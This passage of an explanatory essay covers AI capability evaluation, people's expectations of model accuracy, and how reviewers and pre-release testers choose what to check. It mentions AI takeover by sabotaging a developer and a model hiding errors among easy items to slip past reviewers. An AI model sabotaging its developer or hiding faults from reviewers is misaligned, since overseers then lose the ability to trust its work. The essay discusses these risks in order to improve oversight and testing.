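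Human help matters more, because if a person does the last step and succeeds 95% of the time, the plan's chance of success rises to 73% without any improvement in the model. People may therefore be able to misuse a model well before it could do the same harm alone. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, although the model could not replace the company's own researchers.

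If attempts were independent, three unnoticed attempts at the last step would also raise its success rate from 20% to 49% and the whole plan's to 38%.

Any particular plan needs all its parts, but another plan may not need the skill an AI lacks. METR acknowledges that an AI could contribute to a takeover by sabotaging the company that develops it. That would not require it to raise money or maintain its own computers. A missing skill is reassuring only if every dangerous plan anyone can think of requires it, and even then models may soon acquire it. They went from no learning on *Earthborne Rangers* to beating the median person in about two months.

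### What people expect of a model

People also make these inferences informally, whenever they see a model do one thing and decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

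For most random pairs of questions, seeing a system's answer to one did not change what people expected of it on the other, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs where it would. They then used the same model to predict people's expectations of eight systems. For users willing to rely on an answer they thought at least 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1. For users who required 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. In one example, people who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

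For cautious users, better models are only slightly more misleading than weaker ones, though the result is often presented as a warning about better models. At the 99% setting, the score is almost exactly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, so they would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. More importantly, they would have been fairly confident in both. People made these judgments after a single answer from an unnamed model, and all eight systems are now obsolete.

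Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) provides the closest later evidence, using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems people found harder were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants expected them to be harder for ChatGPT too. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about three points, roughly half the drop for a randomly chosen person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

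These expectations can persist even after considerable experience. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People did better on the easy problems (78% to 66%) and the AI on the hard ones (66% to 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. The groups were small, with just under 60 people each, but an earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

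The same habit can make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some answers misread the question as a person might, and others in a way no person would. After the less human mistakes, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human ones.

Reading a model's reasoning may not correct these expectations. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 multiple-choice questions about which steps in a model's written reasoning depended on which others. Nobody got more than half right, and a technical background made no difference.

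### Choosing what to check

A reviewer who expects questions that are hard for people to be hard for a model too will spend most of the available time on those questions. Suppose a model answers 20 hard questions with a 10% error rate and 80 easy ones with a 5% error rate, so about two of the hard answers and four of the easy ones should be wrong. Suppose also that checking a hard answer takes ten minutes and checking an easy one takes one.

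With 200 minutes, the reviewer can check all the hard answers and find two of the six errors. Checking all the easy answers first leaves time for 12 hard ones, which would find about five. Human difficulty correctly predicts the model's errors in this example, but a reviewer who checks the hard answers first still finds fewer of them. That order would make sense only if an error in a hard answer did more than five times as much harm as one in an easy answer. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error they look at, but Zhou and colleagues found that people often approve wrong answers to hard questions. A model trying to get something past a reviewer would also do best to hide it among the easy items.

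People who test models before release make the equivalent mistake if they run only the complete dangerous task. In the four-step example, if the last step succeeded 5% of the time instead of 20%, the plan would succeed about 4% of the time, and ten trial runs would probably all fail. Testers would not learn that the model usually succeeds at the other three steps. Testing each step separately would show this, but they also need to test combinations, because steps can conflict, as they did in the DNA designs. They should also vary the format, so that they don't mistake a misunderstood instruction for a missing skill.

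The lagging skill needs the most attempts and the most frequent tests. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 straight failures to show that the rate is below 1%. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts both computing power and better methods) or after six months of other improvements. Six months is too long for a skill that can go from absent to better than the median person in two months. A full reassessment every few weeks would be expensive, but testers could give every new version the few tests that the model still fails.
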